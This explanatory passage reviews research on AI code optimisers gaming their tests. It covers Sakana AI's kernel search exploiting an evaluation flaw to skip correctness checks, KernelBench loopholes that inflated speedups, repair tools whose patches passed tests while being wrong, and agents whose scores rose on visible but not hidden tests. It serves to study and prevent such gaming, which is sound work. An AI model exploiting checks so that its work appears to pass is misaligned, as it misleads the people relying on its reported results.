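Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Each new kernel had to match a reference program's results within a small tolerance. In February 2025, outside analysts could not reproduce the speedups the company had announced. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's response, which acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

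The developers gave a fuller account later that year in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They reran their method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of tests. The kernels ran on average 3.13 times as fast as the reference programs, but only 1.49 times as fast after the developers excluded all tasks with known loopholes. Loopholes gave some kernels apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also describes code that passed the checks without doing the required work, and the lab has since strengthened its tests.

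Each KernelBench task used only one input configuration. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests kernels with several inputs and starting states and measures speed in more than one way. They also had language models screen each kernel before the hardware test. On forward computations, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. It saves computing time but cannot replace the hardware test, because the screening models were right only 73 to 82 per cent of the time.

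The stricter benchmark required kernels to be correct for several inputs, but the search optimised their speed for only one. On two of the three tasks that the developers examined, the kernels lost some of their speed advantage when the input had a different shape, but they kept it on the third and most complex task. The developers did not compare this specialisation before and after the stricter checks, so it may have existed before them.

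An outside test suggests that the original search did not depend entirely on the flaw. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports that the kernels Sakana released ran at 0.82 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch, the reference software, rather than the original 1.13, and that the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The comparison is imprecise because the scripts behind the original figures are not public. When the team reran the search with the flaw corrected, the median speedups were 1.10 over ordinary PyTorch and 1.19 over its compiled version.

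### The missing controlled comparison

There seems to be no published experiment that runs the same MAP-Elites search with and without a constraint and counts the exploits in both sets of results. Such a comparison would measure the constraint's effect on exploits.

The closest case is a study of program repair, *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016). In earlier results for two repair tools, 50 of GenProg's 53 repairs and 28 of SPR's 40 passed all the tests but were wrong. Tan and colleagues examined the wrong repairs by hand, drew up seven kinds of forbidden edit, and ran each tool with and without these bans on 86 real bugs. With the bans, the repairs deleted less functionality and were better at locating the fault, and the tools found most of them faster.

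This controlled test of constraints on a search had encouraging results, but it measured deleted functionality, location and speed and did not count exploits. The bans also came from mistakes made by the same two tools, so they may work less well on a tool that makes different mistakes.

The wrong repairs also show how one exploit can take several forms. Deleting an if-statement or adding a condition that is always false can switch off troublesome code. Among GenProg's wrong repairs, 28 per cent deleted an if-statement and none added such a condition. Among SPR's, 11 per cent deleted an if-statement and 39 per cent added such a condition. Tan and colleagues banned both edits. A ban on deletion alone would still have allowed the one SPR made more often.

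*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports how common exploits are when AI agents optimise code. In thousands of attempts, the agents could see one set of tests while the researchers kept another hidden. The score improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones in 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems. The overall share rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100, which supports the concern that longer searches find more exploits.

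These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, so they include ordinary overfitting as well as exploits of faulty tests. The researchers also had agents criticise their own work, which reduced the share on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and worsened results in some settings. Self-criticism is not a constraint and the searches did not use MAP-Elites, so the results do not show how a ban would affect an archive.

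Anecdotes cannot show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions, but nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place in the same laboratories. Ten exploits would be a rate of 10 per cent in 100 runs, or 0.01 per cent in 100,000. The collection also omits exploits that nobody noticed.

The stories cannot show how often repairs work either, because the outcome depends on when the researchers stopped. Ofria's case would count as a failure if he had given up after his second attempt, and the physicists' might count as a success if they had patched their carbon model once more. A repair that seems to have held might also have failed in a longer run.

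Researchers could test the ten-bullet rule directly by running the bullet hell generator many times with and without the rule, using the same number of evaluations, and then replaying every elite with the motionless player. Comparing the two sets of archives cell by cell would show how often the rule led to a better level, an empty cell or another level that needs no dodging.
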